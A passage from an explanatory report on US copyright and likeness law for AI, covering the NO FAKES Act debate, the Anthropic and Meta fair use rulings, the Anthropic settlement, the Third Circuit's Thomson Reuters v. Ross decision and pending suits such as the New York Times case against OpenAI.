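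Supporters mostly present the bill as protection for everyone. Senator Chris Coons, one of its two lead sponsors, said it was for people "whether they're Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington", in Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*. Doctors have an interest too. In the American Medical Association's *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*, the association's head warned that people were using AI to impersonate trusted voices and promote unproven treatments. These are good arguments for a national rule with a fast way to get a fake removed, since a doctor impersonated in an online supplement ad can't wait years for a court in the right state to act.

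OpenAI also supports the bill. It reaffirmed this in October 2025 in a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston, whose likeness had appeared without his consent in videos made with OpenAI's Sora app. OpenAI probably gives up little by supporting it, since the bill exempts general-purpose tools and does not regulate training.

### The objections

EFF, which represented Lenz and Lessig, opposes the bill outright. It accepts that deceptive replicas do harm, but argues in *NO FAKES is Neither Targeted Nor Proportionate* that existing law deals with many cases and that Congress should only fill the gaps. Fraud, defamation and publicity laws do cover many cases, and in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual sexual images. But people relying on those older laws often have to sue, and may not know whom to sue.

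EFF wrote its most detailed critique about the 2025 version of the bill. It warned that platforms would take down lawful speech and have to install filters, and that anyone could unmask an anonymous critic by getting a subpoena from a court clerk without any proof. It also predicted that small services would struggle with the cost, and noted that some technology giants were content with the bill.

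The sponsors have since addressed some of these objections. Representative María Elvira Salazar, the lead House sponsor, points to a new procedure for uploaders to object and to exemptions for libraries, archives and research institutions. The filtering duty is also narrower than EFF feared. It applies only to copies that match the fingerprint of an identified replica, and the bill defines a fingerprint in a way that practically rules out false matches. That should protect people who upload something merely similar, but someone could also defeat the filter by editing the file slightly. The bill keeps the subpoena, which still requires only a copy of the complaint and a sworn statement of purpose. EFF has good reason to worry about this, because the subjects of anonymous satire are often the most eager to identify the satirist.

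Before the committee vote, *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) still described the bill as another layer of internet censorship. The American Civil Liberties Union and the technology trade group NetChoice also oppose it (Ground News, *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Amy Bos of NetChoice said it gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material. The bill's damages and notary rule support her claim. Public Knowledge, Garcia's employer, joined other civil society groups in a letter about the bill's harm to free expression (*Letter to Senate Judiciary on NO FAKES Act*, 2025).

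Hogg and Garcia call the bill "the DMCA all over again—but for everything". A copyright complaint must involve a copyrighted work, but a complaint under this bill could target any recording or picture of a person. They expect people to use it against authentic material, so that a law against deepfakes would make it harder to know what is real. For instance, a politician caught on video could call the recording a fake and demand its removal. The good-faith rules and the safeguard for genuine videos reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, because a platform risks nothing by removing the video anyway.

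The critics' more original objection is that the bill creates property that companies can acquire, unlike a right to privacy or a right against impersonation. They ask why the law should provide 10-year licences "for each and every person" when only actors and musicians normally sell their likeness. This is partly unfair. People can already license their likeness under state law, often without any fixed time limit, so the 10-year rule would give many of them a new protection. But the critics are right that the bill does more than stop abuse. Protecting people from impersonation wouldn't require letting licensees enforce the right or letting heirs renew it for 70 years.

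In IPWatchdog, Kupferschmid replied that it was "just bizarre" for consumer advocates to argue that fewer people should have rights. He wrote that anyone can be the target of a deepfake, citing families who get calls in a cloned voice from someone claiming to be under arrest, students in fake sexual images, and ordinary people caught up in a local controversy. His organisation, the Copyright Alliance, has no formal position on the bill because the bill is not about copyright.

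Kupferschmid is right that everyone needs protection, but the critics agreed. They objected to the licensing system and asked for "targeted solutions that protect everyone," though they didn't explain what those would be. The NO FAKES Act would help some of the people in his examples more than others. It covers replicas that someone makes available to the public, so it probably wouldn't cover a private scam call to a grandparent, which is already fraud. The students could use the Take It Down Act, though the NO FAKES Act would also let them sue for damages. His best example is the person in a local controversy. A teacher whose faked voice spreads around town could get the recording removed without hiring a lawyer, and the critics' essay offers no comparable benefit.

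The bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, except claims under laws that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act and the rule in Midler's case would therefore survive. States could still pass new laws on sexual or election-related replicas, but they would have less freedom to add other protections. The section on Congress covers broader proposals to override state AI laws.

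### Where the bill stands

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, however, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms.

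On September 30 Blackburn, the other lead sponsor, tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, and Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz chairs the committee that handles technology, and the two have long disagreed about how to regulate AI. The bill could still pass, but Senate leaders would have to use scarce floor time to overcome his objection. In the House, the companion bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced and had moved no further by June, according to Congress Docket's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

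As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. The current Congress ends in early January, and if both chambers haven't passed the bill by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it a fourth time.

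## What trial courts and the Copyright Office have said about training

The NO FAKES Act would not regulate training, so the campaign's main complaint depends for now on how judges apply fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first detailed rulings on that question for generative AI in June 2025, two days apart. Both ruled that training on the books at issue was fair use. William Alsup reached that conclusion without much hesitation, but Vince Chhabria thought that most such training was probably illegal and that the authors in his case had made the wrong arguments.

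### Bartz v. Anthropic

The novelist Andrea Bartz, who later signed the campaign's statement, sued Anthropic in August 2024 together with two nonfiction writers. The company had acquired their books both by downloading pirated copies and by scanning printed ones. Between early 2021 and July 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated books from Books3, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", according to Judge Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic later became nervous about training on pirated books, and in 2024 it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent publishers an email or two about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of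 printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Anthropic argued that all this copying served a single purpose, training. Alsup disagreed and judged the training copies, the scanned books and the pirated books separately.

Alsup held that the training was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative". He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but not each time a reader remembers it or draws on it to write something new. He accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised the books. But the authors had not claimed that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, ever showed users infringing text, and he said that such a claim would have made it a different case. The authors also warned of an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed this would happen, but said they could make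 the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

The court found that scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that Anthropic had paid for each paper copy, replaced it with one digital copy, and not shared that copy outside the company. Under this part of the ruling, a developer can buy a second-hand novel, scan it and train on it without the novelist earning anything.

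The pirated books were different because Anthropic, which had an internal plan to "store everything forever", kept them even after deciding never to train on them. Alsup held that building a permanent library was a separate use in which each pirated copy replaced a purchase, and he ordered a trial on it. He also doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the file immediately and then deleted it. That broader point is a strong hint rather than a holding, because he didn't need it to decide the case.

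### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and eleven other authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million. It found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the rights to license books for AI training, and only one publisher proposed a price. In spring 2023, after the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. This history supports the developers' claim that licensing books is difficult. But Meta gave up on licensing after confirming that Library Genesis already contained most of the books those publishers could offer.

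Chhabria explained his decision in the same court's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). He rejected two theories of market harm that the authors had offered. The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could make it produce more than about 50 words from any of them. That fits the later finding that a Llama model had memorised almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. The same model had memorised almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book, so J.K. Rowling might have had a much stronger case.

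The authors mainly argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a possible fee. OpenAI has since made the same argument in New York.

He thought a third theory, market dilution, could have won. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create, so the effect on the market is the most important fair use factor.
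2. A reader who buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one has substituted one for the other, even if the machine copied none of the human's text.
3. One similar book rarely does enough harm to matter, but a model can produce millions with very little time or effort from its users.
4. Training on copyrighted books makes the model better at this. The right comparison is therefore with a model trained without those books, not with a world that has no AI.

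He expected the damage to vary. AI books probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie, he wrote, but they could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed. He thought news articles, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

The authors had barely raised this theory. They left it out of their complaint and their motion, and their evidence was a few pages in which an expert discussed reports of AI-generated books on Amazon. They did not show that Llama could write such books, that the books competed with Silverman's memoir or the other plaintiffs' books, or that anyone's sales had fallen. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on the authors' sales after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria therefore ruled for Meta, but wrote that the decision bound only these thirteen authors and did not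 make Meta's training lawful in general. Two days later he also dismissed their claim that Meta had illegally removed copyright information from the books, on the ground that the copying was fair use (Sookman, 2025).

Market dilution is a coherent theory, but the fourth step will be hard to prove. An author would have to show how much worse a model would write without copyrighted books, and how many more copies of her own book she would then have sold. A large publisher could perhaps do this for a whole genre, but an individual novelist probably couldn't, especially one of the lesser-known writers Chhabria most wanted to protect.

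### The rulings compared

| Factor | Anthropic: training | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: downloading and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | For fair use; highly transformative | Against; a library is a separate use | For; highly transformative |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against, but of little weight |
| Amount copied | For; training reasonably required whole books | Against | For; whole books train a model better |
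| Market harm | For; competition from new works doesn't count | Against; replaced purchases | For, because the authors had no evidence of dilution |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

On training, the judges decided every factor the same way. They disagreed most sharply about competition. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt", since a child who learns to write doesn't become a product that anyone can use to generate countless books. Chhabria's argument is stronger on the facts, but the legal question is closer. Alsup's view fits older rulings, including *Sega*, in which the court tolerated competition from new works, while Chhabria's fits the wording of the statute, which covers the effect on the market and makes no exception for competitors who copy nothing. Chhabria considered and rejected the copyright scholar Matthew Sag's argument that only infringing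 output should count.

They also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their eventual purpose, and thought that calling them piracy assumed what he had to decide. Different facts explain part of the disagreement, because Meta downloaded books only for training or related tests, while Anthropic kept a general library. But Alsup's broader doubts about piracy would also apply to Meta. Chhabria said that downloading could weigh against a developer if it helped the pirate sites stay in business, for example through advertising revenue, but the authors suing Meta had no evidence of that. He left open their separate claim that Meta had passed pieces of books to other users while downloading them.

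Chhabria's ruling also weakens the developers' argument that training uses only material that nobody owns. Meta had relied on *Sega*, in which a games company copied code to reach its functional parts. Chhabria answered that writers express themselves through their choice and order of words, so a model that learns from those choices depends on expression that copyright protects. But he made this point under the second fair use factor, which rarely decides a case.

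Both judges refused to count lost training fees as market harm. This is the most serious problem in the rulings for the campaign, which treats existing licensing deals as proof that the law requires licences. Under these rulings, even hundreds of such deals would not help an author win.

A judge in New York might see this differently. In a brief filed there in October 2026, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that a robust market for AI training licences exists and that harm to it counts against fair use. The brief cites a 1994 ruling against the oil company Texaco by the appeals court whose rulings bind the New York judge. That court counted the fees Texaco would have paid to photocopy journal articles. But it did not regard the photocopying as transformative, so the precedent helps authors only if they can show that AI training isn't very transformative either.

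### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled before the trial over its pirated library, agreeing in August 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. It is the largest copyright class action settlement in history. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave final approval on July 20, 2026, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

The settlement covers 482,460 works, which comes to $3,109 for each. Had the case gone to trial, the authors could have asked for statutory damages, which vary enormously:

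| | Per work | For all 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The authors therefore got about four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the highest possible award. Some objected that this was too little. But Alsup had noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, and Martínez-Olguín thought a verdict in the billions might not survive appeal. The range also helps explain why Anthropic settled, since even the ordinary maximum would have cost it almost ten times as much.

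By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%, a very high rate for a class action. Their lawyers asked first for $300 million and then for $187.5 million, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million, just under 7% of the fund. Expenses, a reserve for administration and $15,000 for each of the three lead plaintiffs account for another $20.9 million. In a calculation reprinted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan divided the remaining $1.378 billion or so by the number of claimed works and got $3,127 each. This is slightly more than the whole fund divided by all the works, because the money for unclaimed works goes to the owners who filed.

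Most authors will receive only part of that. If a publisher still holds the rights to a trade book, the default is an equal split, or about $1,564 each. An author whose rights have reverted keeps everything, and the split for educational books depends on the contract. Many authors resent sharing the money with their publishers. Writer Beware estimated that Bloomsbury alone would collect about $21 million for its 14,087 listed titles. The split is a small example of the problem the campaign's critics raised, because per-work payments give far more to a company with a big catalogue than to someone who wrote one book.

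Anthropic is paying in four instalments ending in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. Law firms filed two appeals over fees in August 2026, and a class member who objected to the terms filed another on August 31, which may delay some payments.

Many authors whose books Anthropic pirated get nothing from the settlement. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, and it had to be registered with the Copyright Office within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Authors outside the settlement can still sue, but without timely registration they can't claim statutory damages. They would have to prove their actual losses, which for one pirated copy may be the price of a book.

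Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It doesn't have to destroy its models. Some objectors wanted it to delete the models or set up a licensing scheme, but the judge said these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement.

Alsup had already held that the training was fair use, and the claim still headed for trial concerned Anthropic's pirated library. News reports were often unclear about what the settlement money was for. Associated Press (2026) wrote that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies "to train its Claude chatbot". Alsup did find that Anthropic had trained some models on parts of the pirated collections, but the company stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released model on files from the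 two libraries covered. The copyright owners gave up all their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, including any over training. They kept their claims over what its models produce and over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onwards.

The payment of $3,109 per book is therefore neither a licence nor a market price for training. The settlement also didn't resolve the fair use question. Alsup's ruling on training stands, but other judges don't have to follow it, and the case ended before an appeals court could review it. Pirating books can cost a developer $1.5 billion, while buying and scanning them costs what Alsup called "many millions". That gives companies a strong reason to buy books but a much weaker one to ask authors for permission.

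### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, published its own view on May 9, 2025, six weeks before the rulings. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, the Office concluded that some training uses may be fair and others may not. On several points, the Office was closer to the campaign's position than either judge was.

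The Office accepted that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but said the degree depends on the model's purpose. It thought training for research deserves more leeway than training a model to produce work for the same audience as the originals. It also rejected the comparison with human learning that Alsup would soon rely on. It thought commercial training on vast numbers of works, to produce material that competes with them, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the developer got the works illegally. But it did not think piracy alone should decide a case.

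On market harm, the Office endorsed the dilution theory while admitting that this was "uncharted territory". It also counted lost licence fees, which both judges later refused to do. It said these losses weigh against fair use where licences are available or likely to become available. Where licensing is impracticable, it said, there is no market to harm, and this factor may favour the developer. That approach would help a record label or a large publisher more than the owner of a personal blog, whose work no developer could sensibly license individually. The Office advised the government to let the licensing market develop without intervention for now, which suits the campaign's preference for voluntary deals over compulsory ones.

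The report's standing has been in doubt almost from the start. The Office released it as a "pre-publication version", and the next day the Trump administration dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter. Some Democrats in Congress suspected that the dismissal was connected to the report. Perlmutter sued, arguing that the president had no power to remove her, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court let her return to work while the case continued.

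The lawsuit is about who may dismiss the head of the Office, not whether the report is right. Even if undisputed, the report would only be advice that judges could ignore, and Alsup didn't mention it. The Justice Department has since sided with the developers in New York, so anyone who cites the Office's position as the government's view will have to explain why the Department disagrees.

### Fair use rulings after June 2025

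The two California decisions still dominated the discussion in late 2026. On October 30, EconoTimes used them to explain the law on AI training, and noted that each judge had ruled on the evidence in his own case. OpenAI relied on both in its September briefs in New York, and Copyright Alliance argued in part of its reply that this reliance was misplaced. A Delaware judge had rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* in February 2025, but Ross's product was a legal search tool that did not generate text.

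PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) reported in July that two federal judges in San Francisco had reached "opposite rulings". That would be misleading as a description of Alsup and Chhabria, who both ruled for the AI company on training, though their reasoning conflicts. The U.S. Copyright Office's case index can mislead in the other direction. Its entry *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* correctly gives the outcome as "Fair use found", but this would surprise anyone who had read only Chhabria's opening pages.

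### How well "theft" fits

Alsup, like the campaign, used the language of theft, but only for Anthropic's downloads from pirate sites. He wrote that Anthropic "stole" these books, and that buying copies later would not absolve it of liability "for the theft". He held that training was lawful, although Anthropic had not asked any of the authors for permission. The artists' statement calls that kind of unauthorised use theft.

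Chhabria's view of training is much closer to the campaign's, since he expected developers would generally have to pay. Yet he didn't call training theft, and he wrote that a developer that loses on fair use will often just need to buy a licence. He objected to training because it could ruin the market for human work, not because the companies had failed to ask permission. An author who could prove that she had refused permission, but not that she had lost sales, would probably have lost before either judge.

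Calling AI training "theft" is easier to defend than calling it theft "plain and simple", because the results in these two cases depended on where a company got its books, whether it kept files it didn't need, and what evidence of lost sales the authors brought to court.

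## The first appeals ruling and the lawsuits still pending

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training is fair use. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. The ruling helps the campaign, but Ross's product had little in common with ChatGPT, and most of the lawsuits against generative AI companies have not reached an appeals court.

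### How headnotes became training data

Lawyers use Westlaw to search court opinions, which anyone may copy. Thomson Reuters's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each opinion, and link each headnote to the passage it comes from. They try to keep each headnote under 800 characters and generally follow the judge's wording, but a headnote has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

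Ross's founders, three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted lawyers to be able to type an ordinary question and get back relevant passages. The company had about ten million court opinions, but it also needed examples of good and bad answers for its program to learn from. Writing for the court, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, described how it got them. Ross hired a company called LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 memos in roughly this way:

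1. A drafter wrote a legal question, often by rewording a headnote. If the headnote said that a landlord who knows about a broken lock must repair it, the memo might ask whether a landlord who knows about a broken lock must repair it.
2. The drafter added four to six passages from court opinions as possible answers.
3. The drafter labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great one was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
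4. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program to recognise which passages answer which questions.

Ross therefore got both well-framed questions and, in most cases, the right answers from Westlaw's editors. Its finished search engine showed customers only passages from court opinions, not the headnotes or the memos.

LegalEase used thousands of headnotes, but the ruling covers 2,243. If a headnote closely follows the judge's own words, the person drafting a question may have taken it from the opinion, which is legal to copy. The clearest evidence of copying therefore came from questions that resembled the headnote but not the opinion. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that fit this pattern. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

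On appeal, Ross accepted that LegalEase had copied headnotes and that Ross was responsible for the copying. It argued that headnotes aren't original enough for copyright protection, and that its use was fair in any case.

The court found that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misunderstood merger, a doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. This is a serious concern for legal writing, because there are few ways to say in one sentence that a landlord must fix a lock, and a company that owned the sentence would come close to owning the rule. This part of the ruling matters less for the campaign's members, because copyright clearly protects novels and songs.

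### "An ordinary copyright case"

Ross had called its use "spectacularly transformative", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). The argument has some force, since lawyers read headnotes while Ross used them to adjust a program. But the court focused more on the program's purpose, which, like Westlaw's, was to help lawyers find relevant court decisions. Ross also advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched.

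Montgomery-Reeves summed up the decision by saying that Ross aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judges considered the use only minimally transformative. The reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in the Warhol dispute over portraits of Prince.

The court wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although it appeared to concern the future of legal AI. The court meant that existing rules were enough to decide it. A company had copied a competitor's editorial work to build a rival product, and the judges did not think that using the copies for machine learning changed much.

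The decision they upheld reversed the trial judge's own earlier position. Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge, had left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters instead, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains. He found that two of the four fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters. The other two favoured Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and Ross did not show them to the public.

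Bibas also distinguished *Sega*, the precedent on copying software that OpenAI and Meta rely on. Accolade had to copy Sega's code to learn how the console worked, but Ross didn't need headnotes to access the law. Thomson Reuters similarly argued on appeal that Ross could have built its product from the court opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. Ross would have had to pay people to write 25,000 questions from scratch, which is expensive but possible. A company that wants a model to write good prose can't avoid training on prose in the same way, so OpenAI has a stronger claim than Ross did that its copying was necessary.

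### A market for training data

Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had harmed the existing market for Westlaw subscriptions and an emerging market for AI training licences. Bibas accepted both claims in 2025. He held that harm to a potential market for training data was enough, and that Ross had the burden of showing either that no such market existed or that it would not be harmed. Matthew Sag notes in his commentary, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), that market harm carried substantial weight in the decision.

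This part of Bibas's reasoning conflicts with the two California book rulings, in which both judges refused to count lost training fees. His critics call it circular for the same reason Chhabria gave. The facts also slightly weakened Thomson Reuters's position, because it had refused to license the headnotes to Ross and so can hardly have lost a fee from Ross. It may still have lost fees from non-competing buyers if Ross's free use made them less willing to pay.

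Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges at the June 2026 appeal hearing spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether Ross's use was transformative. In *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the law firm Sterne Kessler inferred from the judges' questions that the court might recognise an emerging licensing market even if no established one existed.

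Some coverage has since presented this point as a general rule. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reported that the Third Circuit had held that AI training is not fair use whenever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. If that were right, the campaign would have practically won, since AI companies have signed licences for music, news, books and pictures.

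The ruling doesn't establish that an emerging licensing market is enough to defeat fair use. Lost licence fees bear on only one of the four fair use factors, and the court's summary relies on direct competition and a highly similar purpose, without mentioning licensing. If an emerging market were enough, the judges would not have needed to discuss Ross's ads or customers. It would also be a strange rule, because the first few publishers to sign deals would end fair use for everyone else, including a university that wanted to study newspapers and had no intention of competing with them.

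On a fairer reading, evidence of a licensing market can help a copyright owner in the Third Circuit, especially against a direct competitor. Neither California judge let authors rely on such a market to that extent.

### How far the ruling reaches

The court stressed that Ross's AI was not generative, but copyright lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Jahner's *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026), published before the hearing, points to two more differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the company it copied from.

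Copyright owners read the ruling broadly, as Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance does in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. The best argument for this reading is that Ross lost even though none of its users ever saw the copied text, so a chatbot that sometimes recites a newspaper article looks harder to defend. Novels and songs also get stronger protection than legal summaries, so an author has a stronger case than Thomson Reuters on that factor.

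Developers can reply that the difference in purpose matters more. Ross used research material to build a research tool meant to compete with a particular rival. People use a general chatbot to write code, plan meals and draft emails, and very few of these uses replace a novel. Alsup and Chhabria both called training of this kind highly transformative. Developers can also quote the phrase "ordinary copyright case" to show that the court was not making new law for AI.

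The people who call the ruling sweeping have an interest in doing so. Copyright owners want to use it in other cases. Ross wants the Supreme Court to take the case, so it has to persuade the justices that a lot depends on it. Its lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the decision exposes AI developers to severe liability, according to Faisal. OpenAI and Meta, which share Ross's interest in fair use, would probably prefer judges to think the case was only about headnotes.

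The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. Most of the large AI suits are in New York and California, where judges may follow the ruling or ignore it. Even within the Third Circuit, there is also the April decision for UpCodes, which favoured fair use. The two decisions can be reconciled, since UpCodes had published technical standards that governments had written into law, but they show how much the result depends on what a company copied and why.

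Ross had also pointed the court to a statement by the Justice Department, presumably the one supporting fair use in New York. Thomson Reuters told the judges that the statement did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The court ruled against Ross later that month.

The case supports the campaign's critics more than its supporters on the question of who gains from a licensing rule. Ross closed its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own AI search function. It kept a competitor from training on its work by using the same right to refuse that the campaign wants for artists. The case shows that this right is worth most to a company that owns a lot of material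 and sells AI itself. That does not make the ruling wrong, since Ross had another way to build its product.

### The attempt to reach the Supreme Court

Ross announced on October 7 that it would ask all the Third Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. In its request for more time, described in PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), Ross called the decision the first by an appeals court on AI training and fair use. Ross argued in the petition that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported. Faisal reports that on December 2 the court refused to rehear the case and that Ross now plans to go to the Supreme Court.

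It normally has 90 days from the refusal, which gives it until early March 2027. The justices accept only a small fraction of the petitions they receive. They often prefer to wait for a final judgment, and this case reached the appeals court before the trial court had finished. They may also want to see how other appeals courts rule on generative AI. If they decline, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand, but it will not settle the law in the rest of the country.

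### Who is suing whom

*ChatGPT Is Eating the World*, a blog that tracks the cases, counted 51 American copyright suits against AI companies on October 8, 2025. Copyright owners have filed more since, and some cases have ended. Nearly a year later, the Reuters report in Claims Journal gave the number as "dozens".

The number of lawsuits is a rough measure of the dispute's size, because one class action may represent hundreds of thousands of authors, while several newspapers may file nearly identical complaints. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent 12 suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to one judge in New York, Sidney Stein, so his decisions on fair use could affect many plaintiffs at once.

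The table gives the best-known suits over creative work. Settlements have since removed some of the parties.

| Plaintiffs | Examples, with the year they began | What they mainly object to |
|---|---|---|
| News publishers | New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI (2023); Dow Jones v. Perplexity (2024); Advance and others v. Cohere (2025); Canadian publishers v. Anthropic (2026) | Training, copied passages, and summaries that replace a visit to the site |
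| Book authors | Authors Guild v. OpenAI (2023); Kadrey v. Meta (2023); Hendrix v. Apple (2025) | Training, and downloads from pirate libraries |
| Music companies | Concord v. Anthropic (2023); Universal, Sony and Warner v. Suno and Udio (2024) | Copied lyrics, and training on recordings to make competing music |
| Film studios | Disney and Universal v. Midjourney (2025); Warner Bros. v. Midjourney (2025) | Pictures of their characters |
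| Artists and picture agencies | Andersen v. Stability AI (2023); Getty Images v. Stability AI (2023) | Training on pictures collected from the web |

Of these, the music companies' suits against Suno and Udio probably resemble Ross's case most closely. Both services trained on recordings and sell songs made to order, so they offer listeners the same kind of product as the labels. In its answer to the complaint, Suno admitted training on tens of millions of recordings and called it fair use. The labels can't easily sue over songs that only sound similar, so they need to show that the training itself was infringement. Suno can argue that most of its users are making their own songs, whereas Ross's customers wanted exactly what Westlaw sold. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, but Universal and Sony were not part of that deal.

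In March 2025, in the suit over song lyrics, Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the publishers' lyrics while the case continued. The publishers had claimed that the company was damaging the market for training licences. Lee thought they were in effect asking her to define that market before anyone had decided whether training was fair use. The publishers can now cite the Third Circuit's ruling against that view, though it doesn't bind her.

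Disney and Universal have a simpler case against Midjourney. They filled their complaint with pictures of Darth Vader, Shrek and other characters that its image generator had produced on request, and called the service "a bottomless pit of plagiarism". Copyright protects distinctive characters, so a judge could find that those pictures infringe even if the training was lawful. That argument would do little to help an illustrator whose complaint is that a model has learned her style. She would have to win on the claim that the training itself was unlawful, as the visual artists suing Stability AI are trying to do.

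### The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI

The Times sued on December 27, 2023, after months of talks about a licence had failed. It asked for billions of dollars in damages and for the destruction of models trained on its articles. The complaint combines several claims that would be separate disputes for most creators:

- OpenAI copied millions of Times articles to train its models.
- The models can reproduce articles nearly word for word. The paper attached 100 examples from GPT-4, which it got by giving the model the beginning of an article.
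- Search features in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing summarise current articles, so readers have less reason to visit the site. The paper's product reviews suffer in particular, because it earns a commission when readers click through to a shop.
- The products sometimes attribute false statements to the Times.

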